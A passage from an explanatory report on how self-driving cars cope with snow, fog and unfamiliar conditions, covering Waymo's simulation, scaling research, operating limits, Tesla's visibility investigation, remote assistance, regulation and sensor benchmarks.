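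In late November 2026, nearly three months after the launch, Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. By early December, there were apparently no reports of Waymo carrying passengers without a driver on snow-covered roads, in Denver or anywhere else. The company is also preparing to operate in other cold cities. It started driving in Minneapolis a year earlier (Waymo, *From the road*, 2025) and began tests without a driver in downtown Detroit in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026).

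So the Denver launch is consistent with both sides of the argument. The city's 56 inches of snow fall on a limited number of days, and a company could suspend its service each time and still operate for most of the year. If the cars keep running through ordinary snowfalls in their first winter, a real limit will have moved, but if they stop whenever snow settles, the service will still depend on fair weather.

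The errors that Denver officials have described so far had nothing to do with snow. One car drove into a farmers' market because it mistook a road closure sign, which someone had moved, for the edge of the road. Waymo's cars have also driven into active paving work, including wet asphalt. In these cases the missing favourable condition was an orderly road, and Waymo has published no equivalent of its winter programme for disorderly ones.

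### Practising in simulation

If a fleet rarely drives in snow, engineers can train and test its software in simulation. The simplest kind of driving simulator replays a recorded trip. If the software being tested does something the original car did not, such as changing lanes, the recording has no images from the new position. Engineers can use the recorded images to rebuild the scene in three dimensions, but the rebuilt images get worse as the car moves away from the original route. A replay also includes only situations the fleet has already encountered.

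A world model avoids both problems. It is a learned system that generates what a car's sensors would record next, based on the scene so far and the car's actions. The driving software chooses an action, the world model generates the resulting camera and lidar data, and the software uses that data to choose its next action, and so on. Waymo (2026) announced such a system in *The Waymo World Model*. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to also generate lidar data in the form its own sensors produce.

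Engineers using Waymo's simulation model can change the car's route, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe the scene they want in words. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tropical street lined with snowy palm trees, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never directly observed.

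Simulation can reduce distribution shift by adding examples of conditions that were rare in the training data. Engineers can turn one recorded junction into the same junction at night, in fog and under snow. They can also repeat a near-collision thousands of times without endangering anybody. This answers part of Gigerenzer's objection, since a system can be trained on an event before it happens. But somebody still has to think of the event, or at least of the kind of variation that would produce it. Waymo's engineers thought to simulate an elephant, but it is less clear that they would have thought of a closure sign moved by a few metres.

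### How a simulated storm can mislead

Simulated practice helps only as far as the simulation resembles real conditions, and a simulated storm can look realistic but still be wrong in ways that affect how a car drives.

Genie 3 learned about snow from ordinary videos, which contain no lidar data. Waymo's later training had to supply the link between images and lidar, but Waymo has limited experience of heavy snow, so the lidar data for a simulated blizzard is probably an extrapolation. If the simulated snowflakes scatter less laser light than real ones do, the driving software will rely on lidar at distances where real snow makes it unreliable. Waymo can also convert real dashcam footage into simulations, which it describes as the most realistic and factual, so the invented scenes are presumably less so. The announcement contains no measurement of how closely either kind of simulation matches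 real sensor data.

Grip is even harder to simulate accurately, because video shows what snow looks like but much less about how slippery it is. Suppose a simulator gives a snowy road a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.3, while the real surface has 0.15. At 40 km/h, the car would need about 21 metres to stop in the simulation and 42 metres on the road. Software that has learned to keep a gap of 25 metres could therefore crash on the real road despite never hitting anything in the simulator.

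Simulated traffic can cause a similar error. If the other cars in a simulator are modelled on drivers recorded on dry roads, they will stop promptly in a snowstorm and never slide through a junction.

Developers can look for mistakes in their simulations. Waymo's ice tracks can supply real friction values, and engineers can compare simulated sensor data with recordings from the same snowy street. The strongest check would be to test the system in a real storm it had never trained on and publish the results.

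Waymo's trouble with flooding shows that a company can know about a hazard, have the means to simulate it and issue a fix, yet still struggle with it six months later. Waymo displayed its simulated flood in February 2026. In May it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. It issued a software update and further restricted operations in bad weather, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November cars stalled in the city during heavy rain and blocked junctions, and that the company suspended service there. Waymo has not explained how much simulated flood driving its cars had done, so the episode does not prove that simulation failed.

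### What more data and computing power achieve

The best evidence that learned driving improves with scale is a controlled experiment by Waymo researchers. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The team trained 84 models to take five seconds of traffic history and predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable parameters and were trained at seven levels of computing power, spanning more than a hundredfold range.

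They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what the road users actually did. With model size and data in the best proportion, the loss *L* followed the computing power *C* closely:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞,

where *b* is negative. Every tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the first term by the same factor, so the gains are predictable but get smaller in absolute terms. The second term, *L*∞, is a floor that more computing power does not lower.

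The researchers also worked out how model size and training data should grow with computing power, *C*. The best number of parameters grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C*^0.44, so ten times the computing power calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so needed far more data for its size. They suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, and a model must be trained on a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

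Better prediction also led to better driving in simulation. The team adapted the models to steer a simulated car through 30-second scenarios and counted failures, which fell as the computing power used in training rose. The paper plots this decline but does not give a percentage. The count does not measure safety alone, because a model failed if it caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a car that was too cautious counted the same as one that crashed.

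The floor *L*∞ matters to the dispute with Gigerenzer. It may reflect how unpredictable people are, in which case no amount of data would remove it. Or it may come from the experiment, which reused overlapping examples and gave the models only a basic description of each scene. Baniodeh and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but leave the question open. Even a floor that more data could not remove would not settle whether cars can drive safely, since they can slow down when a prediction is uncertain.

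Other groups' results are mixed, judging by the paper's survey of earlier work. Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving and also found that performance improved steadily with more data, with large gains from adding rare scenarios. Yao and colleagues (2025), who used less computing power, found that their largest models overfitted, or learned the peculiarities of their training data, and warned against scaling past a certain point.

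The Waymo experiment supports the claim that more data improves prediction in the kinds of traffic a fleet already drives in. This is narrower than the claim developers make about new conditions, and the experiment provides no evidence about snow. The models received the positions, speeds and sizes of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images or information about visibility or grip. The researchers did not report results by weather, or for a city excluded from training.

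### One model for many cities

Developers also claim that what a system learns in one city carries over to the next. Waymo describes its software as a single driver that can handle both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. The claim has some outside support, since riders in 14 cities could use the service by September 2026. But each new city still takes work. In Denver, Waymo collected three-dimensional data on the streets, and the first public rides came almost a year after the announcement. In Dallas, the service took 13 months to open to everybody. Bonelli told The Colorado Sun that "every market is different", and that the company has to meet internal targets for safety and ride quality in each one. If the software generalises as well as Waymo claims, these preparations should get shorter.

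Wayve, a British company, wants to avoid much of that local preparation. It trains one end-to-end model to drive from sensor data without a detailed stored map, and argues that the model can drive in new cities and new makes of car with little extra training. If that is right, self-driving cars would no longer need one kind of favourable condition, a detailed map of the area. Test drives in many cities are only weak evidence for the claim when a human is ready to take over, because the human prevents the rare errors that would matter most in a driverless car. A better test would be to compare how often the human has to intervene in a new city and in one where the model trained.

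In 2023, Hu and colleagues at Wayve trained a world model on 4,700 hours of driving, about a hundredth of what Waymo's researchers used. The video it generated improved as the team increased computing power over four orders of magnitude, although better video does not necessarily mean better driving.

Tesla relies on cameras and holds that lidar is not worth the expense when a car already has several of them. It can also collect recordings from a very large number of privately owned cars. This may be the best version of the argument that more data will reduce the limits, because Tesla owners already drive in all kinds of winter weather, while Waymo has to send test vehicles to find snow.

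The value of that data is less clear. Waymo's researchers used only trained safety drivers to control quality, whereas Tesla has to select good examples from ordinary owners' driving. More recordings also cannot restore what a camera failed to capture, such as a pedestrian hidden by snow on the lens. US regulators have been investigating how Tesla's driver assistance performs in poor visibility. In August 2026 Tesla was operating its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, so data from its customers' winter driving had not yet led to a driverless service in a snowy city.

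## The case for limiting where and when vehicles drive

In the third view, a company that parks its robotaxis when snow settles is acting as a careful engineer would. Nobody can gather evidence for all conditions at once, so designers should state the conditions they have evidence for and make the vehicle stop safely outside them. Unlike Gigerenzer, supporters of this view don't ask people to become more predictable, and they allow the limits to change. They disagree with the optimistic developers mainly over the burden of proof, because they would keep a car out of the snow until somebody has shown that it can drive there.

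### Why engineers attach conditions to a safety claim

Engineers in many safety-critical industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documents, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. As Hodge and colleagues describe the process for learned systems, engineers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what each component must achieve. They then collect evidence that each component does this in the specified environment. The resulting claim has the form "if the conditions belong to the set *C*, the risk is acceptably low", and it does not cover conditions outside *C*. Here *C* is the operational design domain, which for a Level 5 car would be the whole world.

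Limiting where and when a vehicle drives can reduce the number of conditions engineers have to test. As a rough example, suppose they distinguish five kinds of weather, four of lighting, six of road and five of road surface (dry, wet, flooded, snowy and icy). They would have 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 600 combinations to test. If they exclude flooded, snowy and icy surfaces, 240 remain. They can add the excluded surfaces later, as they gather evidence.

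Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives a reason why such limits will be needed for a long time. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or road works. Developers can add the missing examples, but Koopman doubts that they will ever finish, and he points to reports that retraining did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove. He thinks covering enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable will take at least another decade, if it can be done at all.

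One objection is that human drivers face no such restrictions. A teenager who passes a driving test in July may drive through snow in January. Koopman answers that people often sense that something is wrong and slow down to give themselves time to work it out, whereas machine learning has no common sense. An examiner can therefore assume abilities in a person that a developer has to demonstrate in a machine. But people also crash in fog and snow, and if robotaxis stay parked, some of their passengers will travel with human drivers instead. A limit stricter than the evidence justifies could therefore lead to more deaths.

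Limits also work better for weather than for disorderly roads. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for the pedestrian, let her cross if she wants to, and then go, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Both scenes contain nearly the same ordinary objects, so it is hard to write a limit that would keep the car away from one and not the other. A company can exclude known road works, but a car will sometimes come round a corner and meet workers who are not yet on the map.

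### From a stated limit to a safe stop

A limit protects people only if the vehicle can act on it. Suppose a robotaxi's designers decide that it must always be able to stop within the distance it can see, *d*. If *t* is its reaction time, its speed *v* must satisfy

*vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*) ≤ *d*.

On a wet road, with a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.4 and a reaction time of half a second, the car needs about 44 metres to stop at 60 km/h and 13 metres at 30 km/h. So it can stay within its limit in moderate fog by slowing down, and it must stop driving only in thick fog. The rule depends on its assumptions being correct, and spilled oil could reduce *μ* to well below 0.4.

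The car then has to monitor the conditions. It might estimate *d* from the distance at which its sensors first detect lane markings and parked cars, and combine this with weather reports. But fog may disable the sensor meant to measure it, and a weather report may miss a patch of fog 200 metres long. Faults in the vehicle can also cause errors. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A car that confused the two scales could read 30 °F, which is just below freezing, as 30 °C and rule out ice.

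A self-driving car needs to detect that conditions are approaching its operating limits while it still has time to respond. At 60 km/h, it travels nearly 17 metres a second. If it starts to brake only when visibility has fallen to 44 metres, and the fog is still thickening, it will soon be unable to stop within the distance it can see. Designers therefore need to allow a margin, for example by making the car slow down once visibility falls below 70 metres.

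When conditions exceed a self-driving car's limits, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which Waymo has compared to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass, according to TNW. The car may pull into a parking space or onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane if it can do nothing better. None of these is safe everywhere. A car that stops in a freeway lane in fog is a hazard to the driver behind, who can't see it, and one that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. The best place to stop may also be some distance ahead, so the car has to keep driving in conditions it was not designed for.

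### How software detects unfamiliar inputs

Designers can name conditions such as fog and ice, but a vehicle may also meet unfamiliar scenes inside its declared domain. To notice them, it needs software that checks its inputs while it drives. Most such detectors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The simplest score is one minus the learned system's own confidence. If the perception software gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05. But learned systems tend to be over-confident about edge cases, so the score can be low when it should be high. Another method uses the network's internal description of the scene to measure how far an input lies from the training examples. In Koopman's example of a system trained only on dry days and wet days, a frozen road is far from both groups, so its distance score should be high. A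 damp road after rain is between the two, perhaps close enough to seem familiar, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. The worker with the stop sign is harder still, because every part of the scene is familiar. When a model has failed to learn from adequate training data, the input it gets wrong is not unusual at all.

Whatever the score, lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes, or about a week without a break, and the scene is unfamiliar in 10 of them. Suppose also that scores for familiar minutes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for unfamiliar minutes have the same spread but a mean of 3. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly good detector.

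| Threshold *τ* | False alarms in 9,990 familiar minutes | Detected, out of 10 unfamiliar minutes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,585 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 227 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At a threshold of 2, each familiar minute has a 0.0228 probability of setting off the alarm, so 9,990 familiar minutes produce about 227 false alarms. The detector also catches 8.4 of the unfamiliar minutes, so fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms are real. The share is this low because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If better training made them ten times rarer, the number of false alarms would hardly change, and the share of real alarms would fall to about 0.4 per cent. The car would therefore become harder to monitor unless the detector improved too.

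The threshold also determines how many helpers a fleet needs. With 1,000 such cars on the road and two minutes of staff time per alarm, a threshold of 2 would keep about 47 people busy, while a threshold of 3 would need only about four but miss half the unfamiliar scenes. Designers can reduce this tradeoff by having the car slow down at a lower threshold and ask for help only at a higher one.

### The US investigation of Tesla's warnings

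The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has spent two years investigating whether one such detector works. It opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The inquiry covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

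All of these cars used driver assistance, so the human driver remained responsible. NHTSA examined whether the system detected when its view became impaired and warned the driver in time.

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and it added "degradation detection" software to recognise when conditions had impaired the cameras. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the software the next day.

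NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, when it closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports Tesla's analysis that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" if the cars had had it. Tesla did not expect it to have helped in the other six. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's records also showed crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

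These findings led NHTSA to upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The nine crashes among these vehicles don't establish a crash rate, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and nobody has published how far these cars drive in fog or glare.

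On 2 July 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. NHTSA asks for the warning thresholds and the counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. Another question asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras.

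In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether specific public statements about Tesla's FSD are accurate. One is a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and another is a post in which the company claimed that it can drive in a whiteout. An engineer who believes in stated limits would consider such posts a safety problem in themselves, because a driver who trusts them has less reason to watch the road in fog.

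Tesla says its systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, according to the Turkish article *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* (September 2026). Tesla is right that the driver is responsible, but drivers' attention tends to fade when a car handles routine driving smoothly. Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the problem of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it.

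Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. By late November NHTSA had apparently announced neither a final finding nor a recall. Tesla began to release version 15 of the software on 21 November. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims that the new version controls speed better in bad weather. It also says that the software monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes, which is odd because the company's defence depends on drivers paying attention.

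The investigation shows that a detector for a well-known hazard can be installed in millions of cars and still miss glare and dust. It covers only Tesla's system, which relies on cameras alone, so it doesn't show that cars with lidar and radar also fail to notice poor visibility. A robotaxi needs a better detector than Tesla's, because nobody on board is watching the road when the detector fails.

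### How remote assistance works, and how it fails

When a robotaxi detects a problem, it can get help from a remote assistant. Typically it slows or stops, then sends camera images and a question to a support centre, such as whether a traffic light is red or whether it may drive round an obstacle. It drives on once the assistant has answered. Koopman considers this design sensible and thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without it, except within very narrow limits. But he objects when companies present their assistants as optional advisers, because the safety of the service depends on them.

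Remote assistance requires the car to detect when it needs help, which depends on the detector and its threshold. The assistant must then understand the scene, and live video may not be enough. If a person is lying in the road, the assistant may have to replay the last minute to learn whether the car hit them or they tripped. A "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile behind the car. Koopman estimates that an assistant could need tens of seconds or longer to understand the situation. At 40 km/h a car travels more than 200 metres in 20 seconds, so remote assistance is too slow for emergencies and helps only if the car has already found a safe way to wait.

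Assistants also need the authority to solve the problem, and some companies may forbid them to move a car remotely. They make mistakes too. If the car isn't sure whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly says it is green, the car has no way to catch the error before it enters the junction.

Koopman says that every incident in the news is "in a very real sense" a failure of one of these steps. That is less informative than it sounds, because any mistake a car makes on its own counts as a failure to ask for help. His list is more useful as a guide to what companies should measure, such as how often a car kept driving when it should have asked for help.

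Remote assistance is weakest when many cars need it at once. Suppose a company has ten assistants on duty and each request takes one of them two minutes, so they can answer five a minute. That is more than enough on a normal day if 1,000 cars make about two requests a minute, because the cars run into trouble at different times. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and 300 cars ask for help within ten minutes. The assistants can answer only 50 of them in that time, even if they ignore all other requests, and need another 50 minutes to answer the rest. Avoiding a queue would take 60 assistants. In practice the wait could be longer, because stationary cars block other cars, which then ask for help too.

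An event that stops one car is likely to stop others nearby, so a company that plans its staffing from average demand will have too few staff when this happens. Koopman urges companies to prepare for such surges and to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before one happens. They can keep extra staff on call, stop sending out cars when a storm approaches, or let the cars proceed with fewer checks, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut.

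### What European and UN rules require

European law makes limits part of a vehicle's approval. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, authorities approve an automated driving system for a stated operational design domain, which Article 2(16) defines to include environmental restrictions such as weather. Annex II requires the system to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of that domain. According to Germany's approval authority, cited by TNW, the small-series procedure limits fully automated vehicles to 1,500 a year across the EU. In California, by comparison, the company decides under Waymo's approved domain when rain or fog is bad enough to suspend service.

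On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, which officials expect to take effect in January 2027. The same requirements appear in two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle approved under Regulation No. 185 can be sold in the other participating countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China supported Regulation No. 26, which does not provide this mutual recognition. Neither text covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's supervised system.

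The regulations require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reports. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and then keep monitoring the vehicles in service. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, adds that the standard applies within the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. A manufacturer can therefore get approval for a car that never drives in snow, as long as it drives well enough in those conditions.

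In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as a "definitive validation of this technology". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the forum extended the drafting group's mandate by three years, so the forum seems to agree that work remains.

Regulators are still discussing several questions about these weak steps. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the UN negotiations, summarises the papers for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. The UN texts call the state a vehicle reaches after giving up a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest term than "minimal risk". Britain asks in one paper how to define this condition, how to assess its risks and whether the system should be switched off afterwards. Japan wants the group to consider end-to-end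 systems separately, because investigators may be unable to find out why one crashed. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on road works and remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027.

A second British paper distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person takes over the driving. It also raises the possibility of new requirements for how a vehicle must perform when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's waiting cars in the San Francisco power cut.

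## What rain, fog, snow and darkness do to sensors and learned perception

Fog can hide a pedestrian from a self-driving car, so that the sensor records almost the same thing whether she is there or not. The car can also miss her when the sensor has recorded her well enough, because its learned perception software was trained on clear days and does not recognise her in fog. Hand-written software would also miss a hidden pedestrian, so that failure is a reason to drive carefully in fog but not an argument against learned software. Only the failure to recognise a pedestrian the sensor has recorded supports the claim that learned systems cope badly with change.

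Researchers can separate the two causes by retraining the same software on data from the bad weather. If accuracy returns, the data contained the necessary information. Any remaining loss comes from either missing information or something the software has still not learned.

### What bad weather does to each sensor

In fog, a camera receives less light from an object and more light scattered by the fog, so the object's contrast fades. The fraction of contrast that remains at distance *d* is exp(−*αd*), where *α* measures how quickly the fog removes light from a beam. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses the standard definition of visibility, *V*, as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent, so *α* = ln 20/*V*, or about 3/*V*.

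A lidar pulse has to travel to the object and back, so the fog weakens it twice. For an object at distance *R*,

*P*(fog) / *P*(clear) = exp(−2*αR*),

where *P* is the strength of the returning pulse. If visibility is 50 metres, *α* is about 0.06 per metre. An object 50 metres away then returns exp(−6), or about 0.25 per cent, of its clear-air signal. Lidar returns also weaken with the square of the distance, so this one would be as faint as a return from the same object a kilometre away on a clear day. A van 30 metres away would return 2.7 per cent of its clear-air signal, while a camera would retain about 17 per cent of the van's contrast.

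Fog also reflects part of the pulse before it reaches the object. If this reflection is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in empty air, so fog can hide a real car and make the lidar detect an obstacle that isn't there.

The formula treats fog as equally thick all the way to the object, as does the widely used simulation method in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), but real fog is often patchy. It leaves out the pulse's early reflections, which depend on droplet size as well as visibility, according to *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024). It is also based on visibility, which describes visible light, while lidar uses infrared.

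The formula also doesn't give the distance at which an object disappears, which depends on the lidar's sensitivity and the object's reflectivity. In the measurements in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), the lidar could detect the rest of a car but not its tyres and windows. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) tested four lidars in a fog chamber. With visibility below 40 metres, their range was well under 25 metres even for a target that reflected 90 per cent of the light. Those sensors are now old, but the range is also short in Panwar and colleagues' more recent simulation, which has almost no returns from beyond 36 metres when visibility is 50 metres.

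A car that detects obstacles 36 metres ahead can stop in time from about 54 km/h on a wet road, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a reaction time of half a second. It would have to drive more slowly to allow for dark objects, which lidar detects at shorter range.

Fog hardly affects radar, because radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review, rates radar's performance as high in both rain and fog. It rates cameras as poor in both, and lidar as medium in rain and poor in fog. But radar has a lower resolution than either, so it is less useful for telling what an object is.

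In darkness, a camera has less light, while lidar and radar emit their own signals. Snow and ice can cover all three sensors, which is why Waymo heats and cleans its own. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars face a cloudy future* (2019) describes a driverless shuttle in Denver whose sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain that year.

### How much of the loss is misreading

Panwar and colleagues carried out the retraining test in simulation. They generated about 133,000 moments of driving, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, with the vehicles in the same places. They trained an object detector, YOLOv8-m, on clear images and tested it in fog. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. The detector scored 0.692 in clear air.

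| Visibility in simulated fog | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear images, with the best fog removal | Trained on foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

In the thickest fog, the detector trained on clear images lost 61 per cent of its score, and training on foggy images recovered 89 per cent of that loss. In thinner fog, this training recovered the whole loss. The original detector had therefore failed mainly because it misinterpreted the images.

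Using software to remove the fog from the images first recovered only 40 to 50 per cent of the loss. A fixed formula from 2009, which uses no training data, helped the detector about as much as a modern neural network that the researchers had trained on their own foggy images. The network's images looked much more like the clear originals, but this did not help the detector find more vehicles. Fixed algorithms rarely match learned ones in perception, and even here a learned detector still had to find the vehicles.

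The results for lidar were very different. On vehicles within 40 metres, a detector trained in light fog scored 0.913 in light fog and 0.755 in dense fog. Training it on dense fog instead raised the dense-fog score only to 0.764, and the best mixture of densities raised it to 0.783, so retraining recovered less than a fifth of the loss. Panwar and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the scarcity of lidar returns in dense fog, a physical limit that more training data cannot overcome.

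These figures probably overstate how well the camera performs in fog. The simulation adds fog to clean images by formula, so it may preserve faint outlines that noise would hide in a real camera's images. The test also used a separately trained camera detector for each fog density, whereas a real car has to handle all of them. The dataset labels only vehicles with four or more wheels, so the test did not measure detection of pedestrians or cyclists.

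### Changing one condition at a time

Panwar and colleagues tested detectors on fixed images. In such "open-loop" tests, the software's output has no effect on what it receives next. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these tests cannot show whether small errors build up or whether the car recovers from them. In a closed-loop test, the software steers, and the next image depends on where it has steered.

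In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that uses recordings of real drives to generate the view from wherever the simulated car goes. Their software received camera images and controlled the steering and throttle. The main training set was 14 drives recorded on rural roads in dry summer daylight, with other cars present. They then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user, separately and in combinations of up to three. They ran 100 simulated drives per test and counted a drive as a success if the car reached the end without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road.

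| Change between training and test | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |

Moving the software from familiar country roads to a city reduced its performance more than four times as much as moderate rain did, even though the city images were just as clear.

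The effects of different changes were not additive. The combination of city and night was slightly easier than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting makes edges visible. The largest drop, from autumn to spring, may reflect too little training data as much as the change of season, because the one autumn-trained model whose training set Mallak and Maalouf describe had learned from a single drive.

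Changing how the software processed images reduced the losses most. A small vision transformer, a type of neural network, succeeded in 57.2 per cent of drives across all the changed conditions when trained from scratch, compared with 40.4 per cent for an older type, a convolutional network. Average success rose further when the small transformer used image features from large general-purpose vision models already trained on huge collections of pictures. It reached 84.0 per cent with features from DINO and 88.5 per cent with features from BLIP-2. When three conditions changed at once, the version trained from scratch succeeded 49 per cent of the time and the BLIP-2 version 90 per cent.

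The network trained from scratch succeeded in every drive under its training conditions. Using DINO's features recovered about 63 per cent of the average drop in success under other conditions, and using BLIP-2's recovered about 73 per cent. All the versions drove from the same kinds of camera image, so the images contained most of the information they needed. DINO is the more realistic remedy because it processes an image in about 40 milliseconds. BLIP-2 takes about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels more than 26 metres.

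More varied training also helped. The BLIP-2 version, trained only on rural summer days, succeeded in 60.6 per cent of drives in a city on a dry summer day. Adding rural night driving to its training raised this to 70.1 per cent, while success in the original conditions fell from 100 to 98.3 per cent.

More data alone helps less than Mallak and Maalouf's paper suggests. They report a gain of 11.8 percentage points from increasing the training set from 5 drives to 14, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points. The choice of data could matter more than the amount. A model trained on five drives in winter snow succeeded in 98 per cent of tests with one changed condition, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained on five summer drives. Most of that advantage disappeared when more conditions changed.

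Each simulated drive lasted less than seven seconds, which is long enough for a car to drift off the road but too short for it to get through a complicated junction. The software had no lidar or radar. The study therefore shows how easily a small camera-based system can misread unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't measure how often a robotaxi would do so.

### Detectors trained only in clear daylight

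In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran an open-loop test using photographs of real bad weather. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset. Without further training, the detectors then had to find cars, buses, trucks and people in about 3,100 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC.

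| Detector | mAP in clear daylight | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

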